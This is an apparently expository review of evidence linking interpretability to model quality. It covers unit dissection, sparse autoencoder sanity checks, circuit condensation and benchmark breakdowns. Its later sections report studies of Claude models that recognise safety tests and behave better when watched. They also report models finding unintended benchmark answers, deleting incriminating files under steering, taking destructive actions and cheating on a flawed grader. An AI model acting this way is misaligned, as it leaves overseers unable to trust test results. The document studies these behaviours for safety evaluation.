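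### Rotating a layer

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, counted the concepts that individual units in image classifiers detect. A unit here is one channel of a convolutional layer, and it has an activation for each region of the image. Bau and colleagues used images in which people had labelled the pixels with concepts such as "lamp", "leg" or "red". They marked the regions where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the pixels labelled with each concept:

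overlap = (area in both) / (area in at least one)

A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeded 0.04, and a layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected.

They then applied a random rotation to a layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. This replaced each of the layer's 256 units with a weighted mixture of all of them. The rotated layer detected 80% fewer concepts.

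An invented example with two neurons shows why a rotation need not affect the classifier's answers. The first neuron outputs 1 if the image contains a dog, and the second outputs 1 if it contains a car. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives

r1 = 0.71 × dog + 0.71 × car

r2 = -0.71 × dog + 0.71 × car

| Image | Original neurons | Rotated neurons | 0.71 × r1 - 0.71 × r2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | (0.71, -0.71) | 1 |
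| Car | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 |
| Dog and car | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) | 1 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The first rotated neuron responds equally to dogs and cars, and the second outputs 0 both when the image contains neither and when it contains both, so neither neuron is a clear detector any more. But the next layer can recover the original dog signal by using the weights in the last column, and the car signal in the same way. The next layer can undo any rotation exactly, as in the two copying networks, so the accuracy is the same on any data.

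This argument applies to measures that score individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder can learn features along any direction, so rotating it together with the layer would preserve its features and reconstruction error. The argument also shows only that a model can be more interpretable without being more accurate. It doesn't show whether interpretability and accuracy tend to go together in the networks that developers train.

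Bau and colleagues' evidence on this was mixed. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet, but accuracy was 50.5% with it and 50.0% without it. A version with a layer three times as wide had many more detectors but was 0.5 points less accurate. Across a range of networks, however, those with more object detectors tended to provide better features for a new task, recognising human actions. In the journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), they take this as a sign that interpretability is relevant to how well a network's features generalise. But the networks formed two clusters, one trained with human labels and one without, so the type of training may explain much of the correlation.

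### Training for or against class selectivity

To find out whether an interpretable property improves accuracy, researchers can change the property and measure the effect. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, did this for class selectivity, the degree to which a unit responds to one class of image more than to others. If a is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and b is its average for all the other classes, then

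selectivity = (a - b) / (a + b)

A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Leavitt and Morcos added the average selectivity to the quantity that the network minimises in training:

loss = classification error - α × average selectivity

A negative α discourages selectivity, and a positive α encourages it. Earlier studies had mostly ablated single units in trained networks. Such ablations can miss the importance of a property that several units share, and they cannot show whether the network needed to learn it.

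Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 copies of each network for each setting. In ResNet18, trained on a set of small photographs called Tiny ImageNet, reducing the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as at 0.35. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and the strongest setting cut it to about 25%. In ResNet20, trained on another image dataset, a 20-fold reduction in selectivity lowered accuracy by only about 2 points.

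A network could satisfy the penalty by rotating its activations, which would move the selectivity from single units into mixtures of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the mixtures with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, so the networks had not simply moved the selectivity into mixtures.

A unit can be interpretable without being selective for one class. A wheel detector responds to cars, buses and bicycles, so it has low selectivity for any one of them, but its meaning is clear. The experiment shows that making units more class-selective can harm a network, but it does not test the effect of interpretability in general. The effect of selectivity may also depend on the stage of training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that preventing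 the usual rise in selectivity during the first passes through the data lowered training accuracy.

### Do better vision models have clearer units?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured interpretability with human judgements instead of labelled concepts. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Random guessing would be right half the time. The study collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models.

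When the examples were natural photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model, although the models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%. Larger models and larger training sets did not give clearer units. GoogLeNet, the smallest model and almost a decade old at the time, was at least as interpretable as the newest ones. When the examples were synthetic images designed to activate each unit, the more accurate models tended to score lower on interpretability.

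Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) later found a flaw in this test, which they describe in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal little about what the unit detects. People should then have been right 50% of the time, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could use the weakly activating examples to rule out an answer. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for the ResNet and 80% for the transformer. The transformer is therefore about 26 points above its new baseline, and the ResNet about 23.

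Colin and colleagues used a different test and studied features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. Participants clicked where they thought a feature would activate in a new image, or described the feature in their own words. The table gives the click score (chance is 50), the similarity between participants' descriptions, and participants' average confidence from 1 to 5. The first two models learned from labelled ImageNet photographs. The others are foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many later tasks.

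| Model | Click score | Agreement of descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2, even though it had the lowest scores for clicks and agreement, so a model can seem easier to understand than it is.

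Colin and colleagues found no correlation between the interpretability scores and performance on any of the benchmarks they examined. With six models, however, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The study could therefore easily have missed a moderate relationship, though it is better evidence against a strong one. Models whose features activated in small areas of the image tended to be easier to interpret, but this finding comes from the same six models.

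At least one automated measure gives different results. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports lower interpretability for vision transformers and for smaller, less accurate convolutional networks. Better convolutional networks may therefore have clearer units by that measure. The pattern does not extend to transformers, so a developer could not use it to compare a transformer with a convolutional network.

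### High scores for untrained networks

A network with random weights is useless at its task, so it is a simple check on any interpretability score meant to track quality. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this check to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used the Pythia family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

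For each model, Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activations of the trained version and three random versions. Two of the random versions had weights drawn at random with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, and one of those two kept the trained token vectors. The third was the model before any training. As a control, they also gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared.

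The language model Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each autoencoder. It then judged whether highlighted tokens in new texts activated each feature. The score was the AUROC, here the probability of ranking a correct highlight above an incorrect one.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The autoencoder's reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the two versions. Random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones mainly in the smallest models.

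Features from the random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, while those from the trained model responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A feature that activates only on the word "dog" is easy to describe, so it can score well even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a structure suited to sparse autoencoders, with each word appearing rarely, and that random layers preserve or even strengthen this structure. They claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders have found learned features in a trained model, not that autoencoders fail to find them.

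In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the trained language model unchanged. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. One baseline used a fixed random encoder, and another used a fixed random decoder. A third let the decoder's directions change during training but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or above. The main tests compared these baselines with fully trained autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

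| Measure | Baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third baseline is less random than it sounds, because its directions can still learn to some extent. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature unrelated to that starting point.

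A test on artificial data gives more direct evidence that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

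The experiments on random transformers show that these average scores don't measure a model's quality. The experiments are weaker evidence about whether models that are easier to understand are better, since the scores may not measure how well anyone understands the computation. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore treat a feature's meaning, its role in the model's computation and its practical usefulness as separate claims that need separate tests.

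### Training with fewer connections

Interpretability and quality may be linked. A network that uses one mechanism for many cases is easier to describe than one with a separate mechanism for each, and it may also cope better with new cases, as Kumar and colleagues argued for unified representations. One way to test this is to build models that are easier to interpret and measure how well they perform.

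In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. For each of a set of simple tasks, they removed as much of the model as they could while preserving its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss (the average error in predicting the next token). Ablating only the circuit for a task severely damaged performance on that task.

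*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models had a meaning that people could state and test, far more than in dense models.

The two models had a similar loss, so the sparse model's smaller circuits did not make it better at predicting text. At a fixed size, forcing more weights to zero makes a model easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and even GPT-2 small has more than 100 million. Gao and colleagues also have preliminary results for "bridges", which translate between the activations of an existing dense model and those of a sparse model trained alongside it. Researchers could use these to learn about the dense model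 by studying the sparse one.

### Condensing a circuit after training

Another approach starts with a finished model and changes it until one behaviour depends on fewer connections. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, does this in repeated rounds:

1. Estimate how much each connection between components contributes to the behaviour.
2. Cut the weakest 30% by replacing what they carry with activations from a prompt that has a different answer.
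3. Train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, so that the model's output through the remaining connections matches the original model's output.
4. Keep the result if accuracy on the task has fallen by no more than 5 percentage points and the model's perplexity on other text has risen by no more than 5%. Otherwise, undo the round and try a smaller cut.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Step 3 trains the adapter on the original model's probabilities rather than the correct answers, to make it less likely to learn a new way of solving the task.

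Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours, including the name task, on eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuit was smaller than the best circuit found by a standard search of the unmodified model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same procedure without adapter training produced larger circuits in 29 combinations, so most of the reduction came from changing the model.

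A condensed circuit belongs to the modified model, but it may still describe the original. The two chose the same answer on a median of 96.5% of test questions. Senthil Kumar also used circuits with equal numbers of connections to predict which questions the original model would get wrong. AUROC here is the probability that a circuit assigns a higher risk of error to a question the model got wrong than to one it got right. The median AUROC was 0.894 for condensed circuits and 0.645 for circuits from the unmodified model. Only 11 combinations allowed the comparison, and the condensed circuit did better in 10. All 11 involved subject-verb agreement or continuing a repeated sequence.

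Part of this advantage may come from imitation. The adapter learned to reproduce the original model's outputs, including its mistakes, while the circuits from the unmodified model had no such training. A small network trained to copy the original might also predict its errors well without sharing its mechanism. Separate evidence suggests that the condensed circuits use connections that already mattered in the unmodified model. In a typical case, the larger circuit from the unmodified model contained all of the condensed circuit's connections, whereas a random set as large as that circuit contained only 8% of them.

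The AUROC measures how well a circuit predicts one model's errors on individual questions. It does not compare models, so it is not evidence that a model whose circuits condense easily is more accurate. Condensing the circuits made the models easier to interpret but slightly worse at general prediction. Accuracy on the chosen tasks barely changed, but perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by a median of 9%.

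### Inspection and repair

A smaller circuit can be worth having because it allows more thorough checks. A circuit with 13 connections has 8,192 possible subsets, and a researcher can test them all to see whether any connection is unnecessary. With 400 connections, there are 2^400 subsets, far too many to test. Senthil Kumar ran the full test on 19 condensed circuits and found that 11 had no smaller subset that preserved the behaviour.

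Small circuits may also make repairs easier. If a fault depends on only a few connections, a developer has fewer places to look and may be able to change those connections without disturbing much else. This still needs testing, since Hase and colleagues found that locating a fact was little help in choosing where to edit it. Condensing one behaviour did not make others easier to locate, so a developer would have to repeat the work for each one.

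Whether these benefits justify a loss of performance depends on how the model will be used. A developer could avoid the loss by studying a condensed copy and deploying the original, but would have to confirm the findings on the original. In the name task, Senthil Kumar swapped the internal signal that steers attention away from the repeated name. The answer flipped as predicted in 93% of cases in the condensed copy but only 64.5% in the original.

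## What can internal evidence add to a benchmark score?

A model's activations can help evaluators interpret its benchmark score. An average can hide large differences, and a high score may not carry over to ordinary use, for instance if the model recognised the test and behaved better than usual.

### Splitting a score by concept

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that scored 54% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, but between 27% and 74% on individual topics. Such topic labels are usually broad, and people often write them by hand. The paper proposes a method, Competency Gaps, that gets much finer labels from a sparse autoencoder. The method runs each test question through a language model and records how strongly each autoencoder feature, which the paper calls a concept, activates. Another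 language model briefly describes each concept, for example as "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions".

Let s be a concept's activation on a question, averaged over the question's tokens so that long questions do not count for more. Let m be the model's score on that question, from 0 to 1. For one benchmark,

coverage = (sum of s over all questions) / (average of this sum over all concepts)

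performance = (sum of m × s) / (sum of s)

A coverage of 1 means that the benchmark activates the concept as much as it activates the average concept. Performance is an average of the question scores that gives more weight to questions that activate the concept more strongly.

In this invented example, a model answers three questions:

| | Model's score | Dates | Addition | Refusing a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
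| Question 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Sum of activations | | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Coverage | | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Performance | | 0.2 | 0.8 | undefined |

The model's accuracy is 67%. Its performance is (0.1 + 0.1) / 1.0 = 0.2 on dates and (1.2 + 0.4) / 2.0 = 0.8 on addition. The benchmark never activates the concept of refusal, so the 67% doesn't measure how well the model refuses requests.

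The low figure for dates does not show that the date caused the mistake on question 3. That question may have been the hardest. If so, the model would have failed it even without the date, and the failure would also lower the figure for every other concept active on it. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave adjusting for difficulty to future work.

### Plenty of football, few refusals

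Bohacek and colleagues tried the method on five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The main suite had ten benchmarks covering factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning, and ethics and bias. They also analysed Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and five general benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and SWE-Bench (repairs to real software).

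In the main analysis, which examined Llama 3.1 8B, a few concepts had very high coverage and most had little. The ten best-covered concepts included discussions of English Premier League football, especially the Manchester teams. The ten least-covered included keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for roleplay. The suite missed 314 concepts entirely, about 1% of the dictionary, including regulatory compliance and an assistant explaining why it needs more information.

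A benchmark can omit a concept without being flawed, since a mathematics benchmark doesn't need questions about football. When Bohacek and colleagues had a language model judge which of Llama's concepts were relevant to each benchmark, the share judged relevant ranged from 4.9% to 34.5% across benchmarks. The concepts missing from a benchmark are therefore candidates for its designers to check.

Low coverage of certain pairs of concepts suggested that MMLU had no questions on the Arab Spring or the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a keyword search and manual review confirmed this. In SWE-Bench, two of the least covered concepts were compilation and computer security, and none of its twelve software projects is a compiler or a security tool. These are the method's best-supported findings because anyone can easily verify them from the benchmark itself. They hold even if the autoencoder's features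 poorly describe how the model computes its answers.

### Weak concepts and their causes

Llama's lowest-scoring concepts included politely rejecting inappropriate requests, dates and durations, palindromes, and addition. Earlier researchers had reported similar weaknesses, along with sycophancy (the tendency to please users), and Bohacek and colleagues treat the agreement as validation. This agreement is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because a dictionary of tens of thousands of concepts offers many chances to match a known weakness. The matches also don't show how many low-scoring concepts correspond to no real weakness.

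The performance scores are at least stable. Their standard deviation was 0.014 over 100 repetitions that each dropped a random fifth of the questions. But stability does not correct for question difficulty, because a concept that appears mainly in hard questions will get a low score every time.

An experiment can test whether a suspected weakness is real. Qwen3-4B had a low score on a feature labelled "Foreign languages, names", so Bohacek and colleagues wrote two versions of a logic question, one with unnamed characters and one with characters called Omar and Mahmoud. Over ten runs of each, Qwen answered correctly 80% of the time without names and 30% with them. If the names made no difference, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about 7% of the time. There was no version with names such as Tom and James, so the presence of any names may have caused the drop. Because the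 researchers changed the prompt and not the feature's activation, the result does not show that the feature contributes to the errors.

The method can detect only gaps that involve concepts in the autoencoder's dictionary, and Korznikov and colleagues found, using artificial data, that such dictionaries can miss many real features. However, the choice of dictionary seems to matter less than one might expect. When Bohacek and colleagues repeated the Llama analysis with activations and an autoencoder from Gemma 2 2B, they found similar themes but not the same individual concepts.

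This makes the method more widely usable, because anyone with the questions and a closed model's graded answers could break down that model's score using an open model's activations. But it weakens the claim that the method grounds the evaluation in the tested model's own representations. If another model's features work about as well, the features may be acting mainly as topic labels for the text.

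### Good behaviour in an obvious test

Breaking down a score doesn't show whether the model would have behaved the same way outside the test. Even a capability score can be misleading in this way. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and obtained the answers in an unintended way. Anthropic later found three more unintended solutions and lowered the model's best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

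The problem is more serious for safety tests, which are meant to show how a model behaves when it has an opportunity to do harm. In 2025, Anthropic examined this problem in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report on testing that accompanied the model's release. One test used 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, designed to elicit misbehaviour such as deleting evidence of wrongdoing. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions, whereas its predecessor, Sonnet 4, took them in about 11% of cases. But more than 80% of Sonnet 4.5's responses also included a remark that the situation looked like a test. Its perfect score could reflect better behaviour in general, recognition of the test, or both.

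Counting such remarks is not enough, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, an article on an AI news site, likens relying on the remarks to expecting exam candidates to report their own cheating. Anthropic found a sign of unspoken recognition by exaggerating the difference between the two models. At each step, it chose the next token using

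logits = new + α (new - old)

where "new" and "old" are the logits of Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. Setting α to 0 gives Sonnet 4.5, and setting it to -1 gives Sonnet 4. With α above 0, remarks about testing became more frequent and often came earlier. In one scenario, the exaggerated version called out the test although Sonnet 4.5 had not.

### Reducing recognition of the test

Anthropic then looked for directions in the model's activations related to test recognition. Some were autoencoder features that had become more active on safety tests over the course of training. The researchers found others by taking pairs of short prompts with opposite meanings, such as one saying a scenario is fictional and one saying it is real, and subtracting the activations on one from those on the other. They then pushed the model's activations away from these directions and reran the tests.

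On the honeypots, every direction tried reduced remarks about testing, and with some directions the rate of misaligned actions also rose. The effect depended on the type of scenario (see table).

| Scenarios | Responses that remarked on a test | Misaligned actions, unmodified | Misaligned actions, highest rate after the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8-9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
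| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests. But recognition does not seem to explain all of its improvement over Sonnet 4, because Sonnet 4.5 took fewer misaligned actions than Sonnet 4 even under the most effective intervention to suppress this recognition. An earlier training snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the same interventions and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4. This suggests that later training improved the model's conduct in ways that do not depend on recognising tests.

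The researchers also tried the pushes in longer conversations run by another AI model acting as an auditor. Some pushes increased concerning behaviour there too, mostly because the model followed harmful instructions. The pushes did not make it pursue harmful goals of its own.

The result shows that 0% on the honeypots is weaker evidence of safe conduct than it appears, but it doesn't provide a corrected score. The 8-9% came from the most effective of 14 directions, and Anthropic had adjusted the steering strength to get a large effect while keeping the output coherent. The real rate in deployment could be higher or lower.

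### Side effects and controls

A strong enough push in any direction might damage the model and make it behave badly. To check this, Anthropic pushed the activations away from ten randomly chosen autoencoder features. The model's remarks about testing decreased less than they did with the selected directions, and it took no misaligned actions. These pushes were the same size as those along the selected autoencoder features, but not necessarily the same size as those derived from pairs of prompts.

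The random features also do not rule out every side effect. A direction related to testing might also carry information about ethical behaviour, so pushing against it could make the model behave worse even if recognising a test had no effect on its behaviour. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because neither the prompts nor the features appear to concern good or bad conduct, but cannot rule it out. A stricter control would use directions for other ideas prominent in the scenarios, such as deadlines or company emails.

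In one response after a push, the model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, whereas the unmodified model usually gives some reasoning when it misbehaves. Anthropic suggests the push may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have impaired its reasoning.

The intervention shows that these directions can affect the model's conduct, but they may have less effect when nobody intervenes. To check, Anthropic had the earlier snapshot respond to each honeypot ten times and compared the activations. Among the responses that did not mention a test, four of the features predicted misconduct slightly better than chance, so they account for only a small part of the variation in conduct. The results could also arise without deliberate deception, since recognising a test could remind the model of its ethical principles.

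### What later system cards report

Anthropic has continued this work on newer models. In the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reports that similar pushes modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions from an operator. Results on other evaluations changed little.

The card gives two interpretations. The model may be more likely to assist misuse in real deployments than the tests suggest. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would also check with real users. The two interpretations imply different levels of risk, and thezvi argues that it should not be very hard to test which is right.

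In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appeared largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Anthropic also used interpretability to examine failures in Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. The analysis indicated that the model recognised these actions as transgressive at the time. A count of harmful actions cannot distinguish such cases from honest mistakes, though the two might need different remedies.

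Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the newest of these models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. For the system card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the automated behavioural audits, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 for test recognition means that the internal evidence links recognition to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

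cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how recognition changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection matters for anyone trying to interpret the safety results. If recognition made the model refuse to delete evidence, the good result might not carry over to real use. If it only made the model ask an extra question, the effect on the result could be negligible. Both cases could count towards the 43%.

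### Did any decision depend on it?

Anthropic left the full results of one group of tests out of the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them to represent the model's behaviour in real situations, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The model had remarked that it was in a test, and Anthropic inferred that it also commonly recognised tests without saying so.

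Interpretability is harder to connect to Anthropic's overall risk judgements. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The stated reason was greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which are behavioural evidence. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low" and referred to the company's August risk report for the argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

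Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes interpretability as one of several sources of evidence about Mythos 5.2, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. It also reports Anthropic's caveat that the model often suspects it is being tested, which makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides largely by impression, though he tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low. Without a stated rule for combining the evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether a different interpretability result would have changed the risk rating.

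### Checks without the weights

In these studies, the developer trains the model, chooses the directions and how strongly to push the model along each one, and decides what to publish. It has a commercial interest in the outcome, and outsiders without the weights cannot repeat the experiment. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the underlying model of Mythos 5.2 before its release. But to check a claim about the model's internal directions, external testers would need to read and change its activations, which ordinary use does not allow.

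Outsiders can still change the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one honeypot identifying it as part of a benchmark of behaviour. The share of runs in which the model took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single scenario, and peralice calls the results very tentative. However, it gives the direction and size of an effect, which is the information cheema wants from the developer.

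But the effect of telling a model that it is in a test doesn't establish the effect of suppressing its own recognition of the test. Fable 5.2 may already have recognised the honeypot in some runs without the added line, so the prompt experiment cannot show how it would behave with no suspicion at all. peralice also ran the model on an ordinary programming task whose grading had an exploitable flaw, and it cheated there. Across a larger set of honeypots, it had taken shortcuts in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Its low rate may therefore partly reflect an ability to spot honeypots.

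Anthropic recommends making examinations of a model's internals a standard part of safety testing before release, but cautions that even a perfect understanding of the model's behavior in artificial tests would probably not be enough. Developers also need to observe it in fully realistic situations. An outside auditor could make the internal examinations more credible without receiving the weights. The auditor would specify the directions, control directions and strengths in advance, and the developer would run the experiment and hand over all the results.

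## Should interpretability findings be used to rank or benchmark models?

MIB and SAEBench, two prominent benchmarks in this field, rank interpretability methods rather than models. MIB compares ways of finding circuits and variables inside language models, and SAEBench compares sparse autoencoders.

### Ranking methods for finding circuits

Mueller and colleagues built MIB around four tasks: the name task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. They applied existing methods to four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and opened a public leaderboard for each of the benchmark's two tracks.

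In the circuit localisation track, a method has to pick out the connections that matter for a task. It proposes circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness of each. Two scores then summarise the curve of faithfulness against size:

CPR = area under the curve

CMD = area between the curve and 1

CPR measures how well a method's circuits do the task, so higher is better. CMD measures how far their behavior is from the full model's, so 0 is best. If the circuits had a faithfulness of 0.8 at almost every size, CPR would be about 0.8 and CMD about 0.2. With a faithfulness of 1.2, CPR would rise to about 1.2, but CMD would still be about 0.2.

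The best methods use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection without a separate run for each. EAP-IG-inputs, the best method overall, had a CMD of 0.04 or less on the name task in all four models, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. On the harder science questions, its CMD in Llama was 0.22. Measuring every effect exactly did not always help. On the name task, exact measurement gave a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the slow procedure left them with too few examples, and that the effects of patching single connections may not predict the effect of patching many together.

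In the causal variable track, a method has to find where a model stores a particular intermediate result. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, while 30 + 47 does not. If a method has found the carry, copying it from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. For most tasks, the score is interchange intervention accuracy, as in the Alpaca study. Distributed alignment search, which that study also used, did best overall, and sparse-autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons.

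These results do not rank the models by quality. With EAP-IG-inputs, Llama had the lowest CMD on the name task, at 0.00, compared with 0.03 for Qwen. But Llama answered 69% of the test questions correctly, the lowest accuracy of the four models, while Qwen answered 99% correctly.

### How stable are the rankings?

*SAEBench* (2025) grades sparse autoencoders on several measures because nobody knows the true features of a language model. Sparse probing tests whether a few autoencoder features are enough to identify a concept, such as a profession. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the features most closely tied to one profession and checks whether probes for other professions still work. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a deliberately biased probe, ablates the features behind the bias, and measures how much of the bias disappears.

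*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six measures from SAEBench, which Chanin helped develop. He scored one autoencoder five times with different random seeds. On the steadiest measures, two autoencoders' scores would have to differ by about 0.01 to rule out noise. On one version of TPP, they would have to differ by 0.083, almost as much as the score itself (0.094).

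Chanin also used artificial activations with known features to compare each score with an autoencoder's true quality. Sparse probing scores tracked true quality fairly well. SCR gave a perfect autoencoder, which contained the exact features, a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. On a real language model, some versions of SCR and TPP gave autoencoders lower scores as training progressed. He recommends against using either SCR or TPP.

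Developers usually compare small variations on one design, and these are the hardest to rank. Chanin trained four such variants of an autoencoder three times each. The differences between variants clearly exceeded random variation on only 7 of 34 scores, and on several of the others, a different variant came first in each repetition. Rankings from different measures had a correlation of 0.44 for very different autoencoders and 0.08 for similar ones. These comparisons used a single language model, Gemma-2-2B. The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5, which suggests that larger test suites would help.

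Scores for circuits can also rank a worse circuit above a better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of circuits on four tasks. A common faithfulness score ranked the worse-behaving circuit higher in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the discovery method. Ablating everything outside a circuit puts its components in different conditions from those in the intact model.

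Grading interpretability methods against experts' published explanations can also give misleading scores. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent that runs its own experiments on circuits. The agent disagreed with researchers who had labelled one attention head a "previous-token" head. On 150 ordinary texts, that head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases, so the label was questionable. The language model behind the agent also showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one task, which would raise the agent's score without any real analysis.

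### The case for interpretation as evaluation

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability could do more than explain models after the fact. Their position paper reports no new experiments and does not propose a leaderboard. They describe three ways a trustworthy explanation could serve as an evaluation, and match each with a scientific standard.

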